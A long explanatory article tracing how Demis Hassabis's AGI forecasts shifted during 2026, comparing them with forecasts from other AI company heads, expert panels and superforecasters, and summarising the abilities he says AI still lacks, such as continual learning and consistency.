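In April he told 20VC that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within the next five years. Asked whether that was closer than he had once thought, he answered, "Not really." The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* accordingly reported that his assessment hadn't changed since 2010. His stated forecast had changed since February, however. The range he gave in New Delhi that month begins in February 2031 and the one he gave 20VC ends in April 2031, so they overlap by about two months.

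During the week of I/O in May, Hassabis forecast AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. The central year was the same as in the founders' original estimate. In January he had left a 50 percent chance that AGI would arrive after 2030, with no limit on how long after, but his May range stopped at the end of 2031. He gave no probability for that range, so we can't tell exactly how much more confident he had become, but he was clearly taking a long delay less seriously.

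### From July to October 2026

Hassabis gave no dates for AGI in his next two statements. In a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and in August he told his staff that he felt it was close at hand. Both statements fit either the May forecast or the October one, so they don't help establish when he changed his mind.

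The essay also repeats the line about the foothills of the singularity. At Stanford he had suggested that people would look back in ten years, but in the essay they will look back "in the decades to come". That date became later even as his AGI forecasts were getting closer.

Hassabis gave the October forecast in an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal, whose magazine had named Hassabis its technology innovator of the year. He now expected AGI in two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029 and warns that outlets disagree about what Hassabis's earlier forecasts were. The October forecast appears to have still been his latest in early December.

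| Date | Occasion | Forecast | Arrival it implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind's founding, as he recalled it in 2026 | "around 20 years" | About 2030 | *Demis Hassabis* |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 | Bove |
| January 2025 | Big Technology interview | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | Kantrowitz |
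| 2025 | Paris, as Minton Beddoes recalled it | 50 percent by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | Big Technology interview | Five to ten years (paraphrase) | 2031 to 2036 | heise online |
| January 2026 | Davos | "still on the same kind of timeline" | Even odds by the end of 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | 2031 to 2034 | Business Today |
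| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "a very good chance of it being within the next five years" | By April 2031 | *Demis Hassabis* |
| May 2026 | Stanford, and interviews that week | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | Essay | "probably only a few short years away" | No date | Hassabis |
| August 2026 | Memo to staff | "close at hand" | No date | Pichai and Hassabis |
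| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal interview | Two to three years (paraphrase) | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

### Steady, accelerating or loosely worded?

If we look only at his 2026 forecasts, Hassabis moved AGI more than four years closer in nine months. In January he gave a range of five to ten years, whose midpoint is the middle of 2033. The midpoint of his forecast was August 2032 in February, the middle of 2030 in May, and April 2029 in October.

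That is probably too dramatic, because it relies on the two longest ranges, and he contradicted the first of them within the same month. He also denied in April that his view had changed much. When he names a year for AGI, it is 2030 or close to it, but when he says how many years away AGI is, the implied range can start as early as 2028 or end as late as 2036. People often choose a round number of years without subtracting the current year from the date they have in mind. The best explanation of his forecasts until May is therefore that he believed fairly steadily in 2030 and expressed it loosely.

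Hassabis's forecast has moved a little more than he suggests when he says it has stayed on track since 2010. His remarks in New Delhi pointed to AGI in the early 2030s, while those in January 2025 could be taken to mean 2028. A government or a student choosing a degree would plan very differently for those dates. He also told Stanford that several developments he had thought were further off were happening now, which suggests that some of the shortening in his forecast during the spring reflected a real change in his view.

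In October, by contrast, he said outright that he was updating his forecast. This is the clearest case of a real change of mind, although he said how far away AGI was, which for him is a less reliable form of forecast than a date.

### How large was the October change?

The midpoint of Hassabis's forecast moved about a year earlier in the five months between the two forecasts, though the exact shift depends on what he meant by "2030" in May. If he meant the whole calendar year, the May range runs from January 2029 to December 2031, with a midpoint in the middle of 2030. The later forecast of two to three years, counted from the interview's appearance around 21 October 2026, runs from late October 2028 to late October 2029. Its midpoint is April 2029, about 14 months earlier. If he meant the start of 2030, the shift is about eight months.

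Most reports, including *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026), instead compared "two to three years" with the "three to five years" he had given earlier in 2026. That makes the change look larger than it was. The middle of the range fell by 18 months, from four years to two and a half, but if the longer figure stands for his May forecast, five of those months were time that had already passed.

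The two forecasts also overlap, since ten of the twelve months in the October range fall in 2029, the first year of the May range. In effect, he moved from the middle of his May range to its early end. The change calls for an adjustment to the May forecast but doesn't mean it was badly wrong.

His range narrowed from three years in May to one year in October, which leaves much less room for error. One year is very narrow for a technology that nobody has built, particularly since he told 20VC that he has "a probability distribution around the timings". Without knowing how much of that distribution falls between late 2028 and late 2029, we can't tell how surprised he would be if AGI came in 2031. The range is better read as his central guess than as the limits of what he thinks possible.

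"Updating nearer and nearer" is an odd phrase if it describes the future, because someone who expects to shorten a forecast next month already has a reason to shorten it today. If Hassabis thinks the evidence will keep bringing the date closer, then two to three years is longer than he really believes. He may only have been describing the past year, in which case the remark is no basis for extending the trend. If the forecast kept shortening at its pace from May to October, it would reach zero years in the middle of 2027, a date he has never suggested.

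### Why did he change it?

Axios reported that Hassabis's May forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. "We can see agents really happening now," he said, and he asked people to imagine how useful they would be in another year. At Stanford that month, he said that agents and their use of tools had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows", although it was still early. He said researchers could now see "what extra things are needed", and that his confidence came from several technologies and uses developing together.

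These reasons do more to raise confidence in 2030 than to suggest that AGI will arrive earlier. If researchers can see what remains to be done, a delay of ten or twenty years becomes less likely, but the remaining work still takes time. Consistent with this, the latest date in the forecast moved earlier in the spring, while the central year didn't change.

In the April podcast, Hassabis said that AI was ahead of where he had expected in most areas, citing video models and Genie, a DeepMind system that generates scenes a user can move through. Yet his timeline had not really changed. Early success with video doesn't bring AGI forward if the obstacle is continual learning, which he said was still missing.

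By the same logic, the October change should mean that he had become more optimistic about the abilities still missing, but he doesn't give that explanation in the published accounts of the interview. Hunt calls the specific technical progress behind the new estimate an "open question".

The Paper says Hassabis based the change partly on the work of Isomorphic Labs, citing the company's new funding and a technical report on its drug design system, IsoDDE. According to the report, IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems involving proteins and the small molecules that bind to them. But the report appeared in February, and the funding also came before I/O. Hassabis knew about both when he said 2030, so neither can explain why he said something else in October. The performance of a specialized drug design system is also weak evidence about general AI.

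Hassabis discussed biology in the interview, and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then leap suddenly. He had drawn a similar lesson from Pong at Stanford, where he said that once something in AI works at all, there is usually a way to improve it. Someone who expects this pattern might well shorten a forecast sharply after a few early successes. That expectation would also explain his calm about abilities that still don't work. This is only a guess about his reasoning, since the reports don't connect the comparison to his date for AGI.

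Hassabis may also have seen unpublished Google results. Hunt stresses that Hassabis, even in his new role, is still part of the effort he is forecasting. His position gives him better information than most outside forecasters have, but makes his forecast hard for them to check.

It also gives him reasons to favour a short forecast. In the July essay he asked for independent testing of frontier models and urged people to use "this precious window before AGI arrives". A closer date makes that request more pressing. But a wish to persuade doesn't explain the change particularly well, because he had the same reason for urgency in May, when he still said 2030. It could have affected how he phrased the forecast.

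### Did his definition stay the same?

Hassabis doesn't seem to have loosened his definition of AGI, at least in words, which would have allowed an earlier forecast without any change in the technology. Minton Beddoes recalled his 2025 forecast as being about a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. In April 2026 Hassabis spoke of all the capabilities "the human mind has", and in July of all those "the brain has". In October the definition was again the full range of human cognitive abilities. For the years before 2025, the evidence is mainly his statement in New Delhi, reported by The Asia Business Daily, that the definition had never changed.

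His definition leaves some room for movement, however, because nobody can check a system against "all" the abilities of the brain. Accounts of the October interview also differ about the test he proposes. InternetUA gives the version he had described to Allen in May, in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901, while Kanchwala describes one in which it stops at 1911 and the system has to discover general relativity. Two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, so he could apply it less strictly without rewording it.

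There is no sign of that in October. According to InternetUA, he still thought AGI would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and coming up with original ideas. He had made the same complaint about consistency in April, when he said models could fail at "quite elementary things" if a user phrased a question slightly differently. His standard for AGI was the same as in the spring, and he now expected a system to meet it by the end of 2029.

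## How do his dates compare with other forecasts?

In May 2026, Hassabis named 2030 as his date for AGI. His forecast was more cautious than those of most other heads of AI companies, but about twenty years earlier than the median forecast from a panel of experts surveyed that spring. Many of these people were forecasting different things. Differences in definition explain much of his disagreement with others in the industry, but very little of his disagreement with the panel.

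### Forecasts from the AI companies

Elon Musk gave the earliest date. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027. He had previously expected this by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known AI predictions, counts that earlier forecast as a miss.

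Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in Paris in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. When Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded him of this at Davos in January 2026, he said he didn't think the forecast would turn out to be far off.

Sam Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That October he set OpenAI a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

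Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Brockman thinks the model qualifies as AGI. His own words were softer in a report of the press briefing quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that people might later look back at Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, a framing much like Hassabis's line about the foothills. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but no longer does. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing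 term.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts an easier milestone that he calls minimal AGI. In December 2025 he gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent and gave 65 percent as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If the earlier forecast included the year 2028, he has both raised the probability and moved the deadline a year earlier.

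### Forecasts from outside

The best-known outside forecasters with short timelines are at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents their scenario, in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The title refers to the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates were later, though readers often took 2027 as their forecast.

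The AI Futures Project now concentrates on a milestone it calls Automated Coder, which an AI system reaches when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

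Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect AGI much later. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the round held from 20 April to 11 May, before I/O, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

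The expert figure is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80 percent chance. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and AGI becomes more likely than not only in the later 2050s. The median expert also put a quarter of the conditional probability before the end of 2039, which works out at 0.8 × 0.25, or about 20 percent. So the panel's answers imply a chance well below one in five for the window Hassabis gave in May. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

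Two prominent sceptics don't offer a rival date. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself highly specialized. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted the same month that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027. That is compatible with Hassabis's dates, since even his October forecast starts in late 2028.

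Anthropic has compared its employees' expectations with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are the shares of people who answered yes, not the probabilities they assigned to the event. The surveys polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August, according to 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, 44 percent of adults answered yes.

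| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast as of May 2026 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | All the cognitive abilities of the human brain | 2030, plus or minus a year (May 2026) | Two to three years (October 2026) |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest (January 2026) | – |
| Amodei | Nobel laureate's level in many fields | 2026 or 2027 (2025); not "far off" that (January 2026, paraphrase) | – |
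| Altman | AGI, without a precise definition | By January 2029 (January 2025) | – |
| Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (October 2025) | – |
| Brockman | AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" | – | The "AGI era" has begun (September 2026) |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50 percent by 2028 (December 2025) | 65 percent before 2028 (November 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 (early 2026) | Slightly earlier (mid-2026) |
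| Panel experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 (April–May 2026) | – |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if before 2100 (April–May 2026) | – |
| LeCun | Rejects "general intelligence" as a concept | No date (December 2025) | – |
| Marcus | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 (December 2025) | – |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | – | 91 percent expect it by 2030 (August 2026) |
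| US adults | The same | – | 39 percent expect it by 2030 (August 2026) |

### Which milestone could come first?

Four of these milestones have definitions clear enough to compare:

- Legg's minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.
- Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks on a task, using whatever a person can use through a computer.
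- The panel's AGI is a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost no more than five times what the human labour costs.
- Hassabis's AGI has all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, including the kind of original thought that led Einstein to relativity.

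Either Legg's or Amodei's milestone could come first. Legg's minimal AGI requires more breadth than Amodei's powerful AI but less skill, an ordinary person's level rather than a Nobel laureate's. A system that proves new theorems but fails at something most people find easy wouldn't be minimal AGI, but it might count as powerful AI, because Amodei only requires that level in "most relevant fields". Today's models are strong in mathematics and coding and uneven elsewhere, so Amodei's milestone could well be the first of the four.

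AGI by Hassabis's definition can't arrive before AGI by Legg's, because a machine with all human cognitive abilities also has the typical ones. Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2027, and Hassabis expects the full version in late 2028 or 2029, so the two founders' forecasts fit together quite well. Hassabis doesn't contradict Brockman either, at least about the technology. He gave his October forecast about seven weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so he was judging much the same public systems as Brockman by a stricter standard.

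Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the panel's. The panel's milestone is harder to reach in some respects. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, limits the cost, and requires a product that people can buy, while Hassabis's AGI could be an expensive laboratory prototype. It is easier in others, because it requires the ability of a professional at the 90th percentile, and a physicist at that level is very good but not as good as Einstein.

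If Hassabis is right, a laboratory will have a machine with every human cognitive ability in 2030. The machine could learn accountancy or law at least as well as a person can, and its makers would have strong commercial reasons to cut its cost. They might need several years to meet the panel's standard, but it is hard to see why they would need twenty. Most of the gap between 2030 and 2050 must therefore reflect a real disagreement about how soon AI will have these abilities.

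The form of the panel's question may explain a little more of the difference. The institute asked panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree AGI exists, and then in what year. Someone who expects their colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than the one when they expect it to arrive. An earlier question had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of "slow" progress. But the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each description, not how likely each one was. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

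Its description of the AGI question is also somewhat unclear. The main text uses the 90th-percentile definition, but a footnote describes a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires more skill but doesn't require the system to cover every occupation. If some panellists had something like the footnote's definition in mind, the 2050 figure combines forecasts of two different milestones.

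### Why do they disagree about speed?

In the Anthropic surveys, staff and the public largely agreed on what AI can already do, as 박정환 reports. They disagreed about how much it will have improved by 2030. US workers expected, on average, that AI would be able to do the work that fills 28 percent of their working time by then, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 percent.

Forecasters disagree partly about whether AI will speed up its own development. At Davos, Amodei based his short timeline on a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next models. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder milestone reflects the same idea, since a company that no longer needs human programmers might improve its AI much faster. Others think experiments, computing power or data would become the bottleneck. The evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts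 and ten superforecasters versions of this question. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement over what existing measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some people expect economically transformative acceleration, while others are sceptical of anything so dramatic.

Forecasters also disagree about how strongly high test scores indicate that AGI is close, so someone with a distant date for AGI may still expect scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A major reason for the difference is that Erdil considers high scores weaker evidence that AGI is close. If he is right, another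 year of record scores should change forecasts very little.

LeCun's objection is more fundamental, because he doesn't think large language models lead to human-level intelligence at all. On that view, improving these models won't bring AGI much closer, and the date depends on when researchers get a different method to work. Hassabis agrees that some abilities are still missing but expects researchers to add them within a few years.

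Finally, a few of the forecasts depend on adoption as well as ability. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, for example, accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but expect people and organizations to change slowly. Slow adoption can't explain much of the panel's date, which requires only that the product exists and is cheap enough, whether or not employers use it.

### Do insiders know better?

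People at the leading laboratories use models before anyone else does, and they use AI more intensively. Sacher and colleagues found that among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts the time a task takes them to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults. The researchers think the two groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the job market. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

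But a software company's employees have jobs that suit AI unusually well, so what they see at work may not carry over to nursing or teaching. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2027 would also be less likely to join Anthropic, which is enough to produce a large gap in a survey even if every employee answers honestly. The companies' leaders have an additional reason to favour early dates, since investors pay for growth that hasn't happened yet. The two questionnaires also differed slightly. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question, but the analysis left those answers out.

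Outside experts are a selected group too. Epoch AI's report covers 421 people who answered a forecasting survey that the website AI Digest advertised on X and in its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 percent expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents were clearly not a random sample of AI experts, so a headline such as "half of forecasters expect AGI by 2030" would be nearly useless without a description of who they were.

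The Forecasting Research Institute recruits more widely, and its panel's views still vary a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty, so a median of 2050 does not mean that experts agree on that date.

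### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Older forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. DeepMind's founders gave the typical answer in 2010 when they said "around 20 years". Many people had said the same in earlier decades and been wrong, though that isn't evidence that the founders were wrong too.

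More recent forecasts can be checked in detail, and many predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with the participants' forecasts. For three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that AI reached. The superforecasters had assigned 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

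The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Over the four questions, the experts averaged 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. In the same tournament, the experts gave a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 percent.

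AI has continued to advance in mathematics faster than many people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues came closer, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to by 2040, still fourteen years after OpenAI's solution. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

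The panel's latest round of forecasts is also already becoming outdated. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. At an 80 percent success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The panellists' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

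Some groups have forecast AI progress well. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They were also close on a test of machine learning research. They expected too much of AI on one coding test (88 percent, against an actual 80.9) and too little in a cybersecurity competition (62 percent, against 82). Their worst miss was on revenue. Although they had unusually short timelines, they predicted combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

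Kokotajlo has a good record too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it covered. According to Todd, events since *AI 2027* was published have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, which seemed very aggressive at the time.

### Should the dates be earlier, then?

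Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, thinks people have been more prone to underestimate AI progress than to hype it. By his scoring of the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

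AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd, because it counts four of the five predictions it has settled as misses, including one each from Musk, Altman and Amodei about 2025. But the site grades each prediction as right or wrong at its deadline, so an event that comes eight months late counts the same as one that never happens. Both accounts can be right if company heads tend to predict events months too early. The site's sample is also tiny and drawn from what it calls the "loudest" predictions. Todd's sample isn't neutral either, since he chose which forecasts to score and some are his own. He is fairly hard on himself, however. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

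People who predict test scores well may also not predict AGI well. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people with later dates. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions likewise did not correlate with their beliefs about long-run risks. Individual participants did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the existing trend. Participants also didn't underestimate every technology, and were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

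The slow forecasts were also right that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, as most of the panel and Todd expected. AI has therefore exceeded expectations mostly on tasks with clear answers and in sales, and AGI in Hassabis's sense requires much more than either.

Still, the panel has underestimated the speed of progress on almost everything that could be checked, so it is probably underestimating it for AGI too. Its median of 2050 therefore deserves less weight than the number of experts behind it would suggest. The panellists also seem to be coming to expect faster progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was AI as important as electricity, the "technology of the century", rose from 38 to 53 percent.

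Company heads' forecasts need the opposite correction. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, Hassabis's "two to three years" would become two to nine, putting AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. There is no good reason to think a rule based on 18 months of evidence works that far ahead, and Hassabis has usually been more cautious than the people it describes. But the rule suggests the wider range he gave in May was a better forecast than the single year he allowed in October.

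## Which abilities does he say AI still lacks?

Throughout 2026, Hassabis said that AI models were brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, stopped learning when training ended, and had trouble planning far ahead or coming up with an original question. He expected researchers to fix all these weaknesses within a few years, perhaps with only one or two new ideas. By December, models had become far better at working through unfamiliar problems, but there was little sign that they could judge which research ideas were good.

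### The list

Most of what Hassabis said about these gaps comes from four conversations. Two took place at Davos in January: an interview, transcribed in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), and a debate with Dario Amodei, transcribed in Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026). In February he repeated much of the list in New Delhi, according to The Tribune's *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026). He went into most detail in April, in an interview at Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of it.

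| Gap | What he said was missing | When in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Even ability, without failures on easy versions of hard tasks ("jagged intelligence") | February, April | The Tribune; StationLM |
| Continual learning | Learning from experience after training has ended | January, February, April | Kantrowitz; The Tribune; StationLM |
| Memory | Keeping what matters instead of everything | January, April | Kantrowitz; StationLM |
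| Long-range planning | Coherent plans that span years | January, February | Kantrowitz; The Tribune |
| Original hypotheses | Posing an important question as well as answering one | January, April | Gee; StationLM |
| Understanding of the physical world | Predicting how objects behave and what causes what | January, May | Kantrowitz; Albergotti |
| Physical skill | Control of a body, as in sport | January | Kantrowitz |

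The last row could matter a great deal to his forecast. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI would need "physical intelligence", and that robotics was still "way off" what elite athletes can do. If he still considers this necessary for AGI, his October forecast requires robots with something like human physical ability by the end of 2029. In later lists he focuses on understanding the physical world, which a system without a body might manage, but he hasn't said he dropped the requirement.

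### One or two missing breakthroughs

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He thought larger versions of existing methods might be enough, but if pushed he would bet that they wouldn't be. In the debate with Amodei the same week, he spoke of "one or two missing ingredients".

By late April, Hassabis had gone from expecting to need a breakthrough to thinking one might not be necessary, although his list of gaps had hardly changed. According to StationLM, he put the odds that any big idea was missing at "about 50-50", and didn't think there were more than one or two.

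He doesn't seem to have repeated the 50-50 estimate in May. It isn't in McDowell's transcript of the Stanford talk, Axios' article, or digifella's *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026), a machine-made summary of Hassabis's interview with Mike Allen. Aperture's *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a page of notes in Chinese, gives the estimate and cites an interview with the newsletter The Rundown on 26 May. But the estimate almost certainly comes from the Y Combinator interview, which the page also cites and dates to 2 May. Hassabis had given the estimate only three weeks before I/O, so he probably still believed it.

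Hassabis's "one or two" refers to ideas, while the table lists seven gaps, so he must expect either a single idea to close several gaps or existing methods to close most of them. Both are possible. For example, a model that really learned from experience might also remember better and adapt its plans. But "one or two" makes the remaining work sound easier than the list does.

### Jagged intelligence

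In New Delhi, Hassabis said consistency was "probably one of the biggest issues". His usual example is that models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary math mistakes if someone phrases a question in a certain way.

Part of the reason is probably the way developers train models. In mathematics and coding, a computer can check answers, so developers can reward a model for millions of correct solutions. They can't do this nearly as easily for a business plan or a theory in physics. Hassabis similarly said in the debate with Amodei that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their output is verifiable, while a prediction in natural science may need a slow experiment. This explains why models are better at some subjects than at others, but not fully why they fail at an easy question in a subject where they are strong.

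Hassabis thought those failures might occur because models lack something like "introspection" about their own reasoning. He likes to play chess against Gemini and read the reasoning it writes out before each move. Sometimes it identifies a move as a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway. He said one or two tweaks might be enough to fix this.

A model's mistakes are harder to predict from its successes than a person's are, which makes it risky to use unsupervised even if its average score is higher. People are inconsistent too, and psychologists have shown many times that they answer the same question differently when its wording changes. But people who can solve Olympiad problems very rarely get primary school arithmetic wrong, so their employers know roughly what to trust them with.

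### Why models don't learn from use

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, hold everything it learned in training. During training, a computer compares the model's output with a target, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers stop this process when they release the model, so answering questions does not change its weights.

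When a user corrects a model's mistake, the correction goes into the context window, which is the text, sound or video that the model can take into account at one time. The model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

Developers can't simply leave training running, because new training changes the same weights that hold older knowledge. A model that learned one company's accounting rules this way might become worse at French, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual training also raises a safety problem, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one its developers tested.

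Two techniques partly make up for this. In retrieval, software stores documents or notes outside the model, searches them when a question arrives and copies the relevant ones into the context window. The other technique is to make the window long enough to hold a project's whole history. Both give the model information it would otherwise lack, and the notes can include lessons from earlier mistakes. But the model has to find and apply those lessons again each time, and it doesn't become more skilled as a person does after a year in a job.

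At Y Combinator, Hassabis agreed with his interviewer that this was "duct tape". He complained that developers "shove it all in the context window", including things that are unimportant or wrong. People can hold only about seven digits in working memory, while some models have context windows of a million tokens, the small units into which software divides text or video. But he said a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched everything its owner did while awake would need about 1.4 billion tokens for a month. Even with unlimited storage, the assistant would still have to find the memory relevant to the decision at hand, and he said the cost of looking it up was "non-trivial".

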